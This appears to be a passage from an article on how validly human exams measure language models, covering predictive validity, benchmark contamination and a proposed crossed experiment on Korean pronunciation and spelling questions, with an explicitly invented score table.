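The gap is more than three times as large in pronunciation as in spelling, even though the model has no special difficulty with sound. Spelling scores are close to the maximum, which shrinks the gap there. On the log-odds scale, the difference is exactly 1 for both question types. Converting to log-odds is less reliable with real data, because different questions are often hard for people and for models.

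Test-takers' exposure to the questions, or just to the words in them, can have a similar effect. The tests for contamination in Spanish and medical exams showed how hard it is to separate familiarity from real knowledge of a subject.

Even when difficulty or exposure might explain a gap, the question type can still predict where a model will do badly, if new questions are similar to the old ones. A publisher that uses a model to check Korean textbooks could reasonably ask a person to check the pronunciation guides, whatever causes the model's errors there. But the publisher would have no reason to expect the same model to be weak at other tasks that involve rules.

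### Test validity

An exam cannot cover everything its candidates need to know, so examiners infer their wider ability from a sample of questions. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* quotes the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who calls test scores "a small sample of behavior" that matters only if it supports such inferences. For example, a high mark after a dozen practice papers may not mean a student is ready for a more advanced course.

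Researchers can check a test by seeing whether candidates with higher marks later do better at university or at work. If they do, the test has what *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls predictive validity. For school and professional exams, that evidence comes from people, who also have other qualifications. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) points out that doctors take their board exams at the end of medical school. A doctor's pass therefore usually implies training that the exam itself does not test, but a model can pass without that training.

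Sühr and colleagues describe the problem with a simple equation for a test-taker's score on one item:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *ξ* is the ability, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on that ability, *α* is the part of the score that does not depend on it, and *ε* is random error. Suppose a reading question has a large *λ* for people, because those who read well usually get it right. For models that have memorised the answer, *α* is high and *λ* is close to zero. A person and a model could both get full marks, but only the person's mark would be evidence of reading ability.

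*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that a test can go wrong by leaving out part of an ability or by measuring something irrelevant to it. Omissions may matter more for models than for people. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge punished for citing court cases that an AI system had invented. Bar exams have little reason to test whether candidates invent cases, because few law graduates would, but this is one of the first things an employer would want to know about a language model.

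### Why exams are still useful

Official exam answers do not come from the researchers making a claim, and new exams appear every year. A model that correctly answers many new questions that are hard to guess can evidently solve such questions under those conditions, whatever process it uses. Wrong answers are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, since clearer wording or room for written working has often improved scores.

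Test scores can also predict how models will do on other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a University of Oxford thesis, used results from a public leaderboard to estimate a few underlying capabilities. These estimates predicted scores on unfamiliar kinds of benchmark better than estimates based on model size did.

Even Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image-recognition tests with new pictures, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. However, Sühr and colleagues note that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so they doubt that a model's lead over people on one test will carry over to another.

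Exam results provide the strongest evidence when researchers compare a model with itself. If the same model answers the same questions with and without written working, the questions and training data stay constant, so any change in its results beyond chance must come from the working. This comparison provides no evidence about people, but it can identify a cause, which a gap between people and models cannot do alone.

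No More Marking recommends deciding whether to use a model for work by giving it a trial period, as many employers do with new staff. A trial avoids inferring job performance from exam marks, but it takes longer and reveals little about why a model fails.

### An experiment that could find the cause

People outscore language models by more on some Korean questions than on others. To find out why, researchers would have to separate features that usually occur together. Most of KoGEM's phonology questions involve both sound and rules, so their scores cannot show which of the two causes difficulty. A crossed design would include questions with both features, with only one of them, and with neither.

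| | Recall | Rule application |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Pronounce a familiar word whose pronunciation no general rule predicts | Pronounce an invented word |
| **Spelling** | Choose the standard spelling of a familiar word that no general rule predicts | Add the ending that means "rate" to an invented word |

If models have difficulty with rules, people's lead should be larger on rule-application questions about both sound and spelling. If models have difficulty with sound, people's lead should be larger on both kinds of question about sound. Both could be true, and the design would show how much each difficulty contributes to the lead.

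All questions should be new, and the researchers should keep them private until the test is over. Burnell and colleagues also recommend tasks that isolate one ability, in several formats, so that the result does not depend on the quirks of one format. The same Korean speakers should answer all four kinds of question in random order. The choice of people would still affect the size of their overall lead, but it could no longer create a difference between question types the way KoGEM's separate groups might have.

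People and models should both answer some questions immediately and others after working them out, with people making notes and models writing out their steps. If people's lead on rule-application questions disappears when models can write out steps, the gap in immediate answers came from the answer format.

The last part of the experiment would give test-takers at most one piece of the knowledge they need to answer a question. Suppose a question asks how to pronounce the invented word *dak-mo*. The answer is *dang-mo*, for the same reason that *guk-min* becomes *gung-min*. To work this out, a test-taker must know the fact that *m* is a nasal consonant and the rule that *k* becomes *ng* before a nasal. The researchers would randomly give each test-taker the fact, the rule, an irrelevant statement of similar length, or nothing. None of these hints contains the answer, whereas the pronunciations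 that the KoGEM researchers added showed the result of applying the rule.

These invented scores show what the hints might reveal.

| Hint | People (%) | Model (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Irrelevant statement | 90 | 51 | 39 |
| Fact | 90 | 53 | 37 |
| Rule | 91 | 85 | 6 |

In this case, giving the model the rule removes 34 of the 40 points of the gap, so the model could apply the rule when it was supplied. If neither hint helped, separately or together, the model would more likely be having trouble applying the rule or understanding the question. Because people score close to 100% here, the researchers should also compare log-odds or include harder words.

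If a hint helped, that would not show whether the model had never learned the rule or knew it but had failed to use it unprompted. Asking the model to state the rule would help only partly, since Kim and Lee found that small models could use information about sound that they could not reliably report. Similarly, most native speakers would say *dang-mo* without being able to explain why.

The experiment would need many questions. If a model answered 100 recall questions and 100 rule-application questions and got about 60% of each type right, the difference between its two scores would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Differences in difficulty between the chosen words could add to that error. Researchers would also need to test models from several developers before drawing conclusions about language models in general.
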